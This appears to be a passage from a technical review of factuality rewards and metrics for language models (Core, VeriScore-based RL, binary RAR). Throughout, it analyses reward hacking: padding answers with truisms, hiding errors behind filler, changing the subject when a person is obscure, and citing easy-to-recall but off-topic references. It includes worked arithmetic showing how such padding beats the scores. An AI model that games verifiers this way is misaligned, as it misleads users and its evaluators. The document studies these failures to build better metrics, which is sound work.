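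## Core: models tuned to state only the obvious

A model can also score well by writing only what is obviously true, even if the verifier makes no mistakes. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned two models to do this: Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2023, and GPT-2, a 2019 model that stores very little information about most people. Both models are long out of date, but current rewards still use the scoring methods they beat. Jiang and colleagues also built a filter, Core, that removes most of the advantage of stating the obvious.

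### Easy facts and repeated facts

Jiang and colleagues first wrote biographies of five people by hand in two styles. The uninformative style states things that are true of almost anyone, such as that the footballer Adil Rami can move or that the photographer Toyoko Tokiwa has weight. The repetitive style rephrases one probably true fact over and over. For example, the biography of the actor Emmett Skilton repeats for twenty sentences that he comes from New Zealand.

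Mistral then imitated each style for about a thousand other people, and Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned both models on the results. The training examples paired this text with an ordinary request for a biography, so the tuned models wrote in the same style without special instructions. Even GPT-2 learned the uninformative style easily. Its perplexity was 2.36, roughly equivalent to choosing each next word from two or three equally likely options.

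Under FActScore, Mistral's normal biographies scored 54.0%, its uninformative ones 83.0% and its repetitive ones 78.0%. GPT-2 has much less factual knowledge than Mistral, but its uninformative biographies scored 82.2%, far above Mistral's normal ones. GPT-2's repetitive biographies scored just 35.4%, probably because repeating a fact raises the score only if the fact is correct.

The worked example about Ilse Brandvoort assumed that the verifier always accepts a truism. Judging by the 83%, it seems to do so often but not always, perhaps because a Wikipedia article rarely mentions that its subject can move. Adding a truism with an 83% chance of support would raise the example answer's precision only from 0.800 to 0.803. The attack therefore works best where normal answers score poorly. It raised Mistral's score by 29 points on biographies, but by only about 7 on cultural and geographic topics,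 where normal answers already scored about 80%. On medical questions, which Jiang and colleagues scored with SAFE, the gain was 0.2.

Mistral-7B-Instruct also served as the claim extractor and verifier in these tests. Its scores for ordinary biographies correlated closely with GPT-3.5's (0.95), but that does not show how a stronger verifier would score truisms. Because the models learned by imitation rather than from a reward, the experiment shows that empty text is easy to produce and scores well, but not that a model trained on a reward would learn to write it.

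### Hiding errors behind truisms

A second experiment added empty sentences to answers with real content. Jiang and colleagues extracted the supported claims from normal biographies and had GPT-3.5 make each one false with 50% probability. GPT-4o merged the claims back into readable text. The researchers then appended sentences from the tuned models and scored the result.

With enough padding, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the clean originals. When the padding was repetitive sentences, fewer than ten were enough. Suppose, for example, that a biography has 20 claims and 10 are supported, so its precision is 50%. Making five of the supported claims false lowers precision to 5/20, or 25%. Adding ten truisms that the verifier accepts brings it back to 15/30, or 50%. An eleventh raises it above the original's, even though the biography now has five more false claims.

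The more accurate an answer was, the more truisms it needs to recover its score after some of its claims become false. If four of the eight supported claims about Ilse Brandvoort became false, the answer would need twenty truisms to get back to 0.8.

### How Core chooses which claims to check

Core sits between the claim extractor and the verifier. It uses small language models trained to judge entailment (whether one claim must be true if another is).

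Core first tests whether the original sentence entails each extracted claim, because extractors sometimes add information that isn't in the sentence. The user sets p, the minimum share of kept claims that must pass this test. With p at 0.8, Core can keep one failing claim for every four that pass.

Core then compares the claims in pairs. If either claim entails the other, it may keep only one of them. This removes repetition, because paraphrases entail each other.

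Next, each claim gets a weight for how surprising it is. The user supplies a list of statements that are nearly certain for the kind of subject in question, or has a language model write one. For biographies, Jiang and colleagues used nine, including "is a person", "breathes" and "somebody knows" the subject. Another model estimates the probability of the claim given each statement on the list, and the weight is

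> w(c) = −log P(c | h)

where h is the statement that makes the claim c most probable. A certain claim has a weight of 0, and the weight grows as the claim becomes less likely. Core sets the weight to 0 if a separate entailment model finds that the list already implies the claim. (The formula printed for this step does the reverse, presumably by mistake.) Core also subtracts a small amount from every weight, which makes the weight of a truism negative.

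Finally, Core selects the set of claims with the largest total weight while satisfying both entailment rules. The verifier checks and scores only those claims.

Suppose an extractor produces three claims about the astronaut Michael Collins. The probabilities here are illustrative.

| Claim | Probability given the list | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Collins was the command module pilot of Apollo 11 in 1969. | 0.001 | 6.9 |
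| Michael Collins was a pilot. | 0.02 | 3.9 |
| Michael Collins was a person. | 1 | 0 |

The Apollo claim entails that he was a pilot, and being a pilot entails being a person, so Core can keep only one of the three claims. It keeps the Apollo claim, which has the largest weight. If the model had wrongly written 1968, ordinary precision would be 2/3, but precision under Core would be 0/1. Without the weights, Core might keep "Michael Collins was a person" instead, and the wrong answer would score 1/1.

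The weights can also penalize guessing. If a model writes that a coin landed heads and tails, an extractor might produce the combined claim and one claim for each side. Checking the two sides separately would give a score of 50%. But the combined claim is so improbable that it outweighs the other two together, so Core keeps it instead and the score is 0. This only works if the extractor produces the combined claim. A model that put "heads" and "tails" in separate sentences would probably avoid the penalty, since neither claim entails the other and Core has no rule against keeping contradictory claims.

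### What the filter gains and loses

Jiang and colleagues scored Mistral's answers on several topics with and without Core. Each cell gives the precision in per cent without Core, then with it.

| Topic and scoring method | Normal | Uninformative | Repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | 54.0 → 49.6 | 83.0 → 36.2 | 78.0 → 21.9 |
| Biographies, SAFE | 61.7 → 61.3 | 84.8 → 29.6 | 80.6 → 14.5 |
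| Culture and entertainment, FActScore | 81.5 → 79.7 | 88.7 → 40.4 | 87.9 → 26.4 |
| Geography, FActScore | 79.9 → 78.3 | 86.7 → 53.7 | 84.9 → 32.7 |
| Medicine, SAFE | 83.4 → 71.3 | 83.6 → 4.2 | 87.3 → 1.8 |

With Core, normal answers score highest in every row of the table. Adding Core lowers the FActScore of GPT-2's uninformative biographies from 82.2% to 0.68%, which suggests that an answer with no claims left after filtering scores zero. In the second experiment, the corrupted biographies never scored higher than the clean ones under Core, however much padding they contained.

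Removing repeats can't by itself explain the fall in the last column. If a model states one true fact twenty times, precision is 20/20 before the repeats are removed and 1/1 afterwards. The more likely reason is that Core keeps the version of a repeated claim that goes furthest beyond the obvious. Paraphrases tend to drift from the original claim, so the version Core keeps may be unsupported. Of the twenty sentences about Skilton, one says he was born and raised in New Zealand and another says his birth certificate names the country. A page that gives only his birthplace supports neither sentence.

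That preference may also lower the scores of honest answers, since an invented detail is often more surprising than a true one. Most of the losses are small, but normal medical answers lose 12 points, possibly because they contain many general statements that are true and easy to predict. If an answer had 12 claims, 10 of them supported, and Core removed five of the supported ones as too obvious, precision would fall from 10/12 (83%) to 5/7 (71%). Some of those five might be things a patient needs to know, such as the well-known fact that chest pain can signal a heart attack.

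### Weak points in the filter

Core depends on its entailment models, and the evidence about their reliability is mixed. Jiang and colleagues found that Core's scores correlated at 0.98 or higher across three different entailment models, but they tested normal answers, not text written to evade the filter. *DnDScore* (2024), which used Core to remove duplicate claims, reports that some duplicates remained because their added context was worded slightly differently. A policy that found such wording could earn several points for one fact.

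The list of near-certain statements is another weak point. It closely resembles the examples used to create the attack, which also mention breathing, having abilities and being known to somebody, so the test favours Core. The list also includes "is famous" and "is a star", which are far from certain for a botanist like Ilse Brandvoort. If a model falsely called her famous, Core would treat the claim as obvious and drop it without penalising the model.

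If anyone used Core as a reward, I would worry more that its weights decide which claims to keep but not how much each one earns. A model that leaves out the Apollo claim earns a full point for "Michael Collins was a pilot", which is much safer to state. One wrong detail loses the whole point under Core, whereas FActScore's overlapping claims would still give partial credit. The policy would therefore do best by making claims just surprising enough to be kept. For example, if Core subtracted 0.05 from each weight, it would drop a claim with a 96% probability given the list but keep one with a 90% probability.

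Weighting the score as well would not be enough, because when points are averaged, a larger weight makes a risky detail lower the score more. Suppose Ilse Brandvoort's ten claims each have a weight of 1 and the fern sentence has a weight of 3. With its 30% chance of support, adding it would give an expected precision of (8 + 0.9)/13, or 0.685, compared with 0.755 without weights. Summing the points works better. If a supported claim earned its weight and a contradicted one lost it, the fern sentence would gain 3 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.6 on average, while a truism would gain nothing.

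### Later metrics: repetition, surprise and importance

Later evaluation methods have adopted Core's rule against repetition more readily than its weights for surprise. *DnDScore* recommends filtering out duplicate claims so that they do not inflate scores, and found that an average of between 19 and 25 claims per answer remained after Core's filtering. Its data also show that the extractor can cause repetition, because rewriting each claim to stand alone copies information from neighbouring claims and makes more of them redundant.

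TriQua merges repeated units for the same reason. In one example, a sentence says that the footballer Ronaldo won two trophies with Corinthians. Splitting it produces four units but only three distinct pieces of information, because the fact that he played for Corinthians appears twice.

VeriScore still has no such rule. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* describes a case where VeriScore counted the claim that Jessie Mae Brown Beavers was a community leader twice, because one copy had "an" where the other had "a".

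Other metrics weight claims by importance instead of surprise. *MAD-Fact* (2025) asks several strong models the same question and gives more weight to claims that more of them mention. *Beyond Precision* (2026) has a language model rate each fact from 1 to 5 on its relevance to the question and, separately, on how central it is to the topic. It then uses the highest-ranked facts as a list of what a good answer should include.

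These weights can rank claims in the opposite order from Core's. Most models would mention that Ilse Brandvoort was a botanist, but hardly any would mention the 212 ferns, so *MAD-Fact* would give more weight to the first claim and Core to the second. Importance seems better for judging whether an answer gives readers what they need, while surprise seems better for detecting padding. Importance is also harder to quantify. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025), which argues for importance weights, concedes that it is unclear where their values should come from.

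### An emptiness test in training

Jiang and colleagues recommend filters like Core, especially where a model can optimise against the score. However, they did not test Core as an online reward, and no later training run appears to have used its surprise weights. The added computation would probably be manageable, since an answer with 30 claims needs 870 pairwise entailment tests, which small models can run in parallel.

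The closest later use of Core's idea is a simpler test for empty sentences in *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to answer questions from retrieved passages. A checker estimates whether the passages support a sentence, then repeats the check with only the user's question as evidence. If the question alone is enough, the sentence gets no reward. For example, "The song was released" gets none when the user has asked about a song. The question replaces Core's list, so nobody has to write a list for each subject.

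A sentence also earns nothing if the model copied it from the passages or if the passages don't support it. Training then compares each sentence with all the others the model wrote for the same question, so a sentence that earns nothing ranks last even in an otherwise good answer. The results below are for Qwen3.5-9B, averaged over five sets of questions.

| Training | Empty sentences | Refusals | Supported sentences in the model's own words, per answer |
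|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | 4.9% | 2.17 |
| Reward for the share of supported sentences | 32.2% | 23.3% | 2.03 |
| The same reward, with a penalty for copying | 82.3% | 79.7% | 1.22 |
| Pham and colleagues' full method | 13.3% | 0.2% | 3.04 |

The standard reward, which included a penalty for drifting from the starting model, increased emptiness only slightly. When Pham and colleagues removed that penalty and tested the model on one set of questions, it mostly copied from the passages. The copied share of its text rose from 39% to 73%, its answers shrank from 74 words to 14, and the share of empty sentences fell a little. Copying was an easier way to produce supported text than stating truisms. A model writing biographies from memory has no passages to copy, so it may be more likely to state truisms.

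Penalising copying made the problem worse. Empty sentences and refusals rose together, both to about 80%, so many of the empty sentences were probably refusals. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar trade-off, in which penalising false claims throughout training made a model's descriptions vaguer and more hedged.

The emptiness test seems to help. When Pham and colleagues removed only that test, the share of empty sentences rose from 13.3% to 19.1%. On one set of questions not used in training, the error rate among sentences in the model's own words rose from 3.7% to 7.5%, although it fell slightly on two other sets. Even without the test, the model wrote fewer empty sentences than before training, so other parts of the method must also contribute. The ablation is a single training run, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

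The test gives no credit to a sentence that only declines to answer, so training discourages refusals. Pham and colleagues found that the trained model refused less often even when the passages did not contain the answer, and on those questions their judge preferred the untrained model's refusals.

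## Meta's reinforcement learning on supported claims

Chen and colleagues trained a policy with a reward for supported claims, whereas Jiang and colleagues gave their models empty biographies to imitate. Chen and colleagues also varied the reward's terms between runs. When the reward included no relevance check, the policy drifted towards statements that were true but general and less relevant to the question.

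### The three terms

The reward is the sum of a precision term, a detail term and a relevance term:

> R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW

VeriScore counts the supported claims (F) and all claims (T). W is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. The weights on detail and relevance are λ and μ. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

The table shows what the precision and detail terms pay when every claim in an answer is supported, using natural logarithms.

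| Answer | Precision term | Detail term, λ = 0.01 | Detail term, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No claims | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One supported claim | 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.069 |
| Nine supported claims | 0.9 | 0.023 | 0.230 |

The smoothing favours the longer answer, but its effect shrinks quickly as claims are added. A tenth supported claim adds only 0.009 to the precision term, and the answers in these experiments averaged about 40 claims or more.

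An answer with no claims can still earn the relevance bonus, which was 0.1 in every run that used it.

### What the policy wrote under each version

Chen and colleagues trained the same model with five versions of the reward. The results are averages over six sets of questions that call for long factual answers. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the base model's.

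| Reward | λ | μ | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
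| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

Supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0 in the precision-only run, so it doesn't show the loss of detail that Chen and colleagues warn about. The rise is larger when measured from the model that reinforcement learning started from, which averaged only 17.5 supported claims after supervised fine-tuning to imitate selected answers.

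When rewarded for precision and detail, the model gave far more supported claims than the base model and less than half as many unsupported ones, but its win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was only 36.9%. This is odd because GPT-4o seems to favor full answers elsewhere in the study, even when they are inaccurate. It preferred the reasoning model QwQ-32B to the related Qwen 2.5 32B in 68% of comparisons. QwQ gave more supported claims (27.3 against 21.9), but its precision was 13 points lower.

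Chen and colleagues found that the model had inflated its precision and detail by adding general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. Their DPO model, trained offline, had a similar problem, with 67.8% precision but a win rate of only 37.8%.

### Why counting supported claims did not help

The detail term, which was meant to stop the model from raising its precision by making fewer claims, counts supported claims regardless of their content. "Immigration lawyers help people apply for visas" therefore adds as much as a date that few people know.

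Suppose an answer has 40 claims, 30 of them supported. The model can add a general claim with a 95% chance of being supported or a specific one with a 50% chance. Ignoring relevance, the expected change in the reward for each is:

| Weight on detail | General claim | Specific claim |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | +0.0052 | −0.0055 |
| λ = 0.01 | +0.0055 | −0.0054 |
| λ = 0.1 | +0.0082 | −0.0039 |

The detail term helps both claims, but it helps the general one more because that claim is more likely to be supported. It does make somewhat riskier claims worth adding. A claim breaks even at a 73% chance of support with no detail term, 72% at λ = 0.01 and 65% at λ = 0.1. A fact the model is 70% sure of would therefore be worth adding only at the highest weight.

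This also explains why precision rose when the detail term was added, which Chen and colleagues call counterintuitive. The answers contained 8.3 more supported claims than those from the precision-only run, and only 0.4 more unsupported ones. If the other claims stayed much the same, about 95% of the added claims were supported, compared with 75% of the claims in the precision-only run. It seems unlikely that a small model could add that many obscure details so reliably, and general statements would fit these numbers better.

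The detail term may not be the only cause of the padding. At λ = 0.01, going from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims raises that term by only 0.002, while the precision term rises by about 0.04, so padding raises the reward even without the detail term. The extra weight may have pushed the policy further towards padding, or one run may have moved further that way than the other by chance. The study gives only one result for each setting, which isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

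### "Who is Leon Wildes?"

Leon Wildes (1933–2024) was an American immigration lawyer who founded a law firm in New York. In an early experiment by Chen and colleagues, their model answered a question about who he was by calling him an immigration attorney and saying that details of his work were not readily available. It then gave many correct facts about immigration law instead.

The paper doesn't give the answer's score, but a hypothetical example shows the incentive. If the answer had one claim about Wildes and 20 about immigration law, all supported, its precision term would be 21/22, or 0.955. An answer that stopped after stating his profession would have scored 0.5, and an attempt at a biography with 12 of 20 claims supported would have scored 12/21, or 0.571. Changing the subject scores highest in this example, and the less information the model has about the person, the greater the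 advantage.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* found similar answers when it retrained a model with this reward, at first without the relevance term. Asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, the model wrote that it might not have any information about him. It then explained that garden designers take account of climate and soil, named a few famous ones, and apologised again for having no information about Suarez. The precision term gave this answer 0.93, but would have given it 0 if the model had said only that it had no information.

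Other answers in that run were about a different subject with a similar name. A request about a humorist called Shaolin produced facts about the Shaolin Temple, which scored 0.84, and a request about Rangi Te Kanawa produced a biography of the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa, which scored 0.67. The Te Kanawa answer at least said that the user might be thinking of someone else. A person reading any of these answers would notice the problem at once.

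### What the study did not measure

The evidence for a drift towards general statements is the fall in the win rate and what Chen and colleagues saw when they read the answers. They do not report how many statements were general, how specific the remaining claims were, or how many statements the extractor left out as unverifiable.

That last number would help a great deal in interpreting the table. Unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to about 10 in the precision-only run, so padding with safe claims, which would have left the count at 22.1, cannot explain the whole improvement. The model could have removed its doubtful claims, corrected them, or reworded them so vaguely that the extractor ignored them. Each of these would lower the count, but they are very different results for the reader.

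The difference can be hard to judge, as two answers about Bellevue Hospital in New York show. The base model wrote that the emergency department had over 170,000 visits a year, a figure that Chen and colleagues mark as invented. The trained model wrote only that the department is one of the busiest in the city. It also left out the year and founder that the base model had given for the psychiatric ward, and added the hospital's street address.

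A factuality reward is meant to remove invented numbers, and the vaguer sentence about the emergency department is better than the precise one it replaced. But the same answer also includes the claim that the hospital "has undergone significant transformations, adapting to the needs of the city", which is true of nearly any old hospital. VeriScore might discard that sentence or find support for it, and neither outcome would lower the score. One pair of answers isn't enough to tell how common such sentences became.

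Some of the vagueness may also come from the examples that the team wrote by hand to generate its supervised training data. In one, about Chicago's Haymarket Riot of 1886, the sample reasoning leaves open whether two or six people died at an earlier demonstration and settles on "multiple casualties". Another includes advice against being too specific when unsure, and omits the names of the teenagers who discovered a cave. The prompt also includes an instruction to give as many specific details as possible, but the model was still exposed to vagueness as a way to handle doubt before the reward was applied.

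*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reports sentence counts for the supervised stage of its rerun, which allow a limited check on whether training led the model to write more text that the extractor doesn't score. After that stage, the model made about 2.0 claims per sentence on biographies, the same as the base model, and 1.7 on general instructions, up from 1.3. These figures give no sign of a shift towards unscored sentences at that stage. The same count after full reinforcement learning would be more useful, ideally with a measure like Core's of how surprising the remaining claims are.

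### The relevance judge as a counterweight

For the relevance term, Chen and colleagues have the untrained base model write its own answer to the question and then judge whether the policy's answer is better. They prompt it to ignore length and not to check facts, since VeriScore does the fact-checking.

Adding this judge to the precision term raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4%. Precision fell by 1.6 points and supported claims fell by one per answer, which seems worth it for the higher win rate. When the reward also included detail at λ = 0.01, the judge raised the win rate from 36.9% to 51.8%, but precision fell by 7.4 points and supported claims fell by 5.5 per answer. Some of those lost claims were presumably the filler that had inflated the scores.

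The size of the bonus for winning the comparison, 0.1, helps explain why it works against gradual padding. In an answer with 30 of 40 claims supported, one more supported claim adds about 0.006 to the precision term. If that claim lowers the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, adding it lowers the expected reward. The answer would need about 24 extra supported claims to make up for going from a certain win to a certain loss.

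A μ of 0.1 does little to deter a complete change of subject. In the Wildes illustration, the real biography would earn at most 0.671 with the bonus, well below the 0.955 for facts about immigration law. For the biography to score higher, either at least 18 of its 20 claims would have to be supported or μ would have to be more than 0.38. At that weight, the reward would depend heavily on the preferences of a judge instructed not to check facts.

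The bonus also has no effect when the judge gives the same verdict on every answer in a GRPO group, for instance when all four change the subject and lose to the base model. This seems most likely for obscure people, where the bonus is needed most. The verdict is only a win or a loss, so a slightly better answer and a much better one get the same bonus.

The reward probably discourages honest abstention too. The base model may invent a confident biography when asked about someone it has no information on, and a judge that ignores factual errors is unlikely to rate "I don't know" higher.

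The main model's win rate averaged 54.4% but varied widely across prompt sets. It won 65.2% of comparisons on LongFact and 59.8% on biographies, but between 50% and 53% on three other sets. It won 47.1% on the hard version of FACTORY, a set of difficult prompts that people had checked. Precision also rose most on this set, from 22.2% to 54.8%, while supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2 per answer. The policy had no search tool and was unlikely to learn many new facts from this training. It may have recalled facts it used to leave out or made more general claims, and the published figures fit either explanation.

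Raising λ to 0.1 with the judge still in place lowered the win rate to 45.7%, which Chen and colleagues interpret as a return of reward hacking. But the extra claims look different from those in the run without a judge. There were 15.2 more supported claims and 6.2 more unsupported ones than in the precision-and-relevance run, so about 71% of the additions were supported, close to the share in that run. The judge may have kept the model from resorting to the safest generalities, even if it couldn't keep the answers on topic.

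The independent rerun found no measurable benefit from the judge. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* trained the model first without the relevance term, then with it. On general instructions, answers averaged 4.8 irrelevant supported claims without the term and 4.4 with it. The untrained model averaged 4.0, so training added only slightly more irrelevant claims in either run. On biographies, both trained models made slightly fewer irrelevant claims than the untrained one.

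This is weak evidence against the remedy, because the rerun lasted only 400 steps, about 11% of the original training, and updated only a small set of added weights. Precision rose by just 1 to 3 points and detail fell, so the policy had little time to exploit the reward or benefit from the judge. The relevance labels are also unreliable. Where two human annotators agreed, they confirmed only 55% of the claims that the automatic filter had labeled irrelevant. The rerun shows that filler raises the reward, but not that training taught the model to write more of it.

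Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not have people validate their results, because checking long answers by hand is expensive. They also warn that training against VeriScore may overfit the model to that method. To reduce this risk, they used Llama-3.3-70B to extract and check claims during training, and VeriScore's own fine-tuned models for the final evaluation.

Scoring with a different model would catch a policy that had learned to fool one particular model, but not one that had learned to use VeriScore's rules. Under those rules, a general statement about immigration law counts as supported and an opinion goes unscored, whichever model applies them. GPT-4o's win rate is the only independent check on these habits, and it measures overall preference rather than specificity. When *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* tested the same kind of reward on Qwen3 models, factuality improved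 but other measures of quality fell.

### Real references on the wrong subject

Goyal's Stanford student project, *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, found a similar drift with a much simpler check. It trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to cite real references when answering medical questions. A program looked up each reference in two scholarly databases and gave it 1 point if it was real or −2 if it was invented. The reward was the average of these scores over the answer, minus a small deduction for sentences that cited nothing.

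At the best checkpoint, the share of invented references had fallen from 85.5% to 76.7%. The model also cited well-known sources, such as the *New England Journal of Medicine*, more often. On a question about how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the untrained model had cited a study of that effect. The trained model cited better-known research on cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. Those papers were easier to recall, and the reward depended only on whether a paper existed.

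The model also became less specific, which the check encouraged. The share of references with a DOI, the code that identifies a publication, fell from 54% to 14%. Goyal reasonably sees this as more careful citing, since a made-up DOI often leads to a different paper. But leaving out the DOI also makes it harder for readers to find the source or discover that it doesn't exist.

The evidence comes from 40 test questions and a single random seed, and the cannabidiol answer is one example, chosen because the model's score fell most on that question. The model could also have raised its average reward by leaving out its references. An answer with no references scored −1, which was meant to discourage citing nothing, but the best checkpoint averaged −1.31. The model kept citing between seven and eight references per answer, perhaps because it so rarely wrote an answer without any that training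 had nothing to reinforce.

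## Binary retrieval-augmented reward: passing whatever is not contradicted

Meta's reward increased with every extra supported claim, which encouraged safe filler. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* instead uses a binary retrieval-augmented reward (binary RAR), which is 1 if the retrieved documents don't contradict the answer and 0 otherwise.

### One verdict for the whole answer

The training questions come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and ChatGPT. GPT-4.1 picked out those that call for checkable facts, and a Google search collected up to ten web pages for each before training. The study discarded questions with fewer than three reliable pages. When an answer is scored, a keyword search picks eight passages of up to 512 tokens (nearly 400 words) each, and the open model Qwen3-32B checks whether the answer contradicts them.

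The verifier is instructed to count wrong dates, numbers and names as errors, along with false causes, events in the wrong order and quotes from the wrong person. It is also instructed never to count missing information as an error, and to accept background that the documents don't mention unless something contradicts it.

The invented biography of Ilse Brandvoort would score 0 because a newspaper dates the opening of the fern garden to 1897 and the answer says 1894. If the model corrected the year and made clear that Clara was the sister who died in 1912, the answer would score 1, even though nobody can trace the sale of 212 ferns. An answer that said only "Ilse Brandvoort was a botanist" would also score 1.

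Reading the whole answer at once could catch some errors that are lost when an extractor splits sentences. Splitting would turn the false claim that the garden closed because Clara had died into two true facts, but here the verifier checks the claim with the "because" intact. To reject it, the verifier still needs a passage that gives the real reason. If the eight passages mention only the closure and the death, the false explanation passes.

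### Better factuality at little cost to usefulness

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, the larger of two models with full results in the study. For long answers, the hallucination rate is the share of claims without support, so an inconclusive claim counts as a hallucination here even though it passes in training. For short answers, it is the share of questions the model gets wrong. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a language model to judge the helpfulness of answers to general requests.

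| Training | Hallucination, long answers (%) | Hallucination, short answers (%) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 18.7 |
| DPO on VeriScore pairs | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 | 18.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, general quality judge | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 | 18.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 14.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, binary RAR | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 | 17.9 |

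Binary RAR reduced hallucination about as much as the VeriScore reward in long answers and much more in short ones, and the model kept nearly all of its AlpacaEval score. On ten tests of general ability, including mathematics and programming, the model averaged 62.2 after training with binary RAR, compared with 61.6 before training and 59.6 after training with VeriScore.

The binary reward's 3.1-point lead over VeriScore in long answers comes almost entirely from biographies, where its hallucination rate was 45.8% and VeriScore's was 51.7%. On WildHallucinations, which asks about many kinds of real-world subjects, the rates were 29.2% and 29.5%. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, the binary reward's overall lead was much larger (37.7% against 46.9%), but it reduced usefulness more, lowering the AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points, compared with 3.3 for VeriScore.

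Most runs lasted about 2,000 steps, but the VeriScore runs were stopped at 1,000 to prevent further damage to usefulness. With more steps, VeriScore might have closed the hallucination gap with binary RAR, presumably while losing more on AlpacaEval. Stopping early limited how far the model hacked the VeriScore reward, while binary RAR kept its AlpacaEval score over twice as many steps.

The VeriScore reward in this comparison also differs from Song and colleagues' original metric in its extraction prompt, which asks for as many fine-grained claims as possible and turns hedged statements into unhedged ones when some documentation backs them. Because it splits responses into finer claims, this version may reward trivial statements more than the original would.

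Binary RAR's reported gains also call for caution because similar gains have held up poorly elsewhere. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reran five training methods, not including binary RAR, and none fully reproduced its published results.

### Could a steady count hide coarser claims?

Training with binary RAR cut the average number of claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies from 30.0 to 13.6. The number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so unsupported claims fell from 21.2 to 5.0. The study concludes that the model learned to leave out uncertain claims while keeping correct ones.

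The unsupported count fell by three quarters, which suggests that the model did not simply replace errors that the documents contradict with inventions that no document mentions, such as the fern sale. The training reward would have passed those inventions, but they would still have been counted as unsupported.

The number of correct claims is less informative about precision. For example, the model might start with three correct claims about Ilse Brandvoort and three unsupported ones.

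| Version | Correct claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | She was a botanist. She came from Haarlem. She opened a fern garden in 1897. | She studied in Leiden. She won a prize in 1901. She sold 212 ferns. |
| After training, doubtful claims removed | She was a botanist. She came from Haarlem. She opened a fern garden in 1897. | None |
| After training, everything made general | She was a botanist. She lived in the Netherlands. She was active around 1900. | None |

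Both trained versions have three correct claims and perfect precision, but the general one has lost the town, the garden and the year.

There are reasons to doubt that Qwen3-8B went this far. The extractor splits detailed sentences into many small claims, so if the model had made everything general, the number of correct claims would probably have fallen as well. In one answer shown in the study, the trained model also avoids the original model's errors about Connecticut and Rhode Island and adds relevant examples of states named after royalty. But that is one chosen example, and a partial shift would be hard to see in the averages.

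Fine splitting can produce the reported pattern by itself. An extractor might split "She sold 212 ferns to a collector in Ghent in 1903" into one supported claim, that she sold ferns, and three unsupported ones about the number, the buyer and the year. If the model shortens the sentence to "She sold ferns", it keeps the supported claim and drops the other three. This improves the answer if the details were invented, but loses information if they were true and hard to find.

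A direct test of vagueness would compare how many of the correct claims contain a date, number or name before and after training. Core's measure of how surprising each claim is could also be used. The AlpacaEval score is only a partial substitute because it covers general requests, and the incentive to be vague is stronger in a biography of an obscure person.

### What happened when the study changed the reward

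The study also tried several variations on the reward. Together they are the closest available comparison of ways to treat an unresolved claim.

| Reward | Unresolved claim | Score for the answer | What training encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | counts against the answer | share of claims with support | high-level, trivially true or irrelevant statements |
| Binary VeriScore | counts against the answer | 1 or 0, with the cut at a VeriScore of 0.5 | dependence on writing style, less useful answers |
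| Contradiction-only VeriScore | passes | share of claims without a contradiction | less relevant true statements |
| Rating-based RAR | can lower the rating | rating from 0 to 10 | styles that the verifier prefers |
| Binary RAR, weak drift penalty | passes | 1 or 0 | very short, uninformative answers |
| Binary RAR, stronger drift penalty | passes | 1 or 0 | answers about as useful as before |

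VeriScore and its contradiction-only version differ mainly in how they treat inconclusive claims. Both led the model to write safe filler, although letting those claims pass should have helped if penalising them were the cause. The evidence is the fall in AlpacaEval scores and the researchers' reading of the answers, so it doesn't show whether one kind of filler was more common than the other.

Filler raises the score under both rewards because harmless claims can offset errors, as they did in Jiang and colleagues' padding experiment. But under binary RAR, an answer with a contradicted claim scores 0 no matter how much filler the model adds.

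A binary score does not prevent this by itself. If only 8 of an answer's 20 claims have support, its VeriScore is 0.40. Adding five truisms would raise it to 13/25, or 0.52, which is over the threshold of 0.5. Under binary RAR, a single contradiction fails the answer, so it can pass only if the error is corrected, removed or made vague enough that nothing contradicts it.

The study attributes binary RAR's success to judging the whole answer and giving a binary score. The rating variant also judges the whole answer with the same kind of verifier, but it uses a finer scale and treats unresolved statements differently. Its prompt tells the verifier to rate its confidence that the answer has no errors, and to give 5 out of 10 when the evidence is ambiguous or unclear. An untraceable detail can therefore lower the rating, whereas it passes under binary RAR. The variant's worse result seems to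 support binary scoring, but it could come from the finer scale, the harsher treatment of uncertainty or both.

### What the theory protects

A later version of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, adds a theoretical argument that binary RAR makes answers with errors less likely while leaving the distribution of error-free answers unchanged. The lay summary includes the stronger claim that models "can't cheat by giving vaguer or shorter answers".

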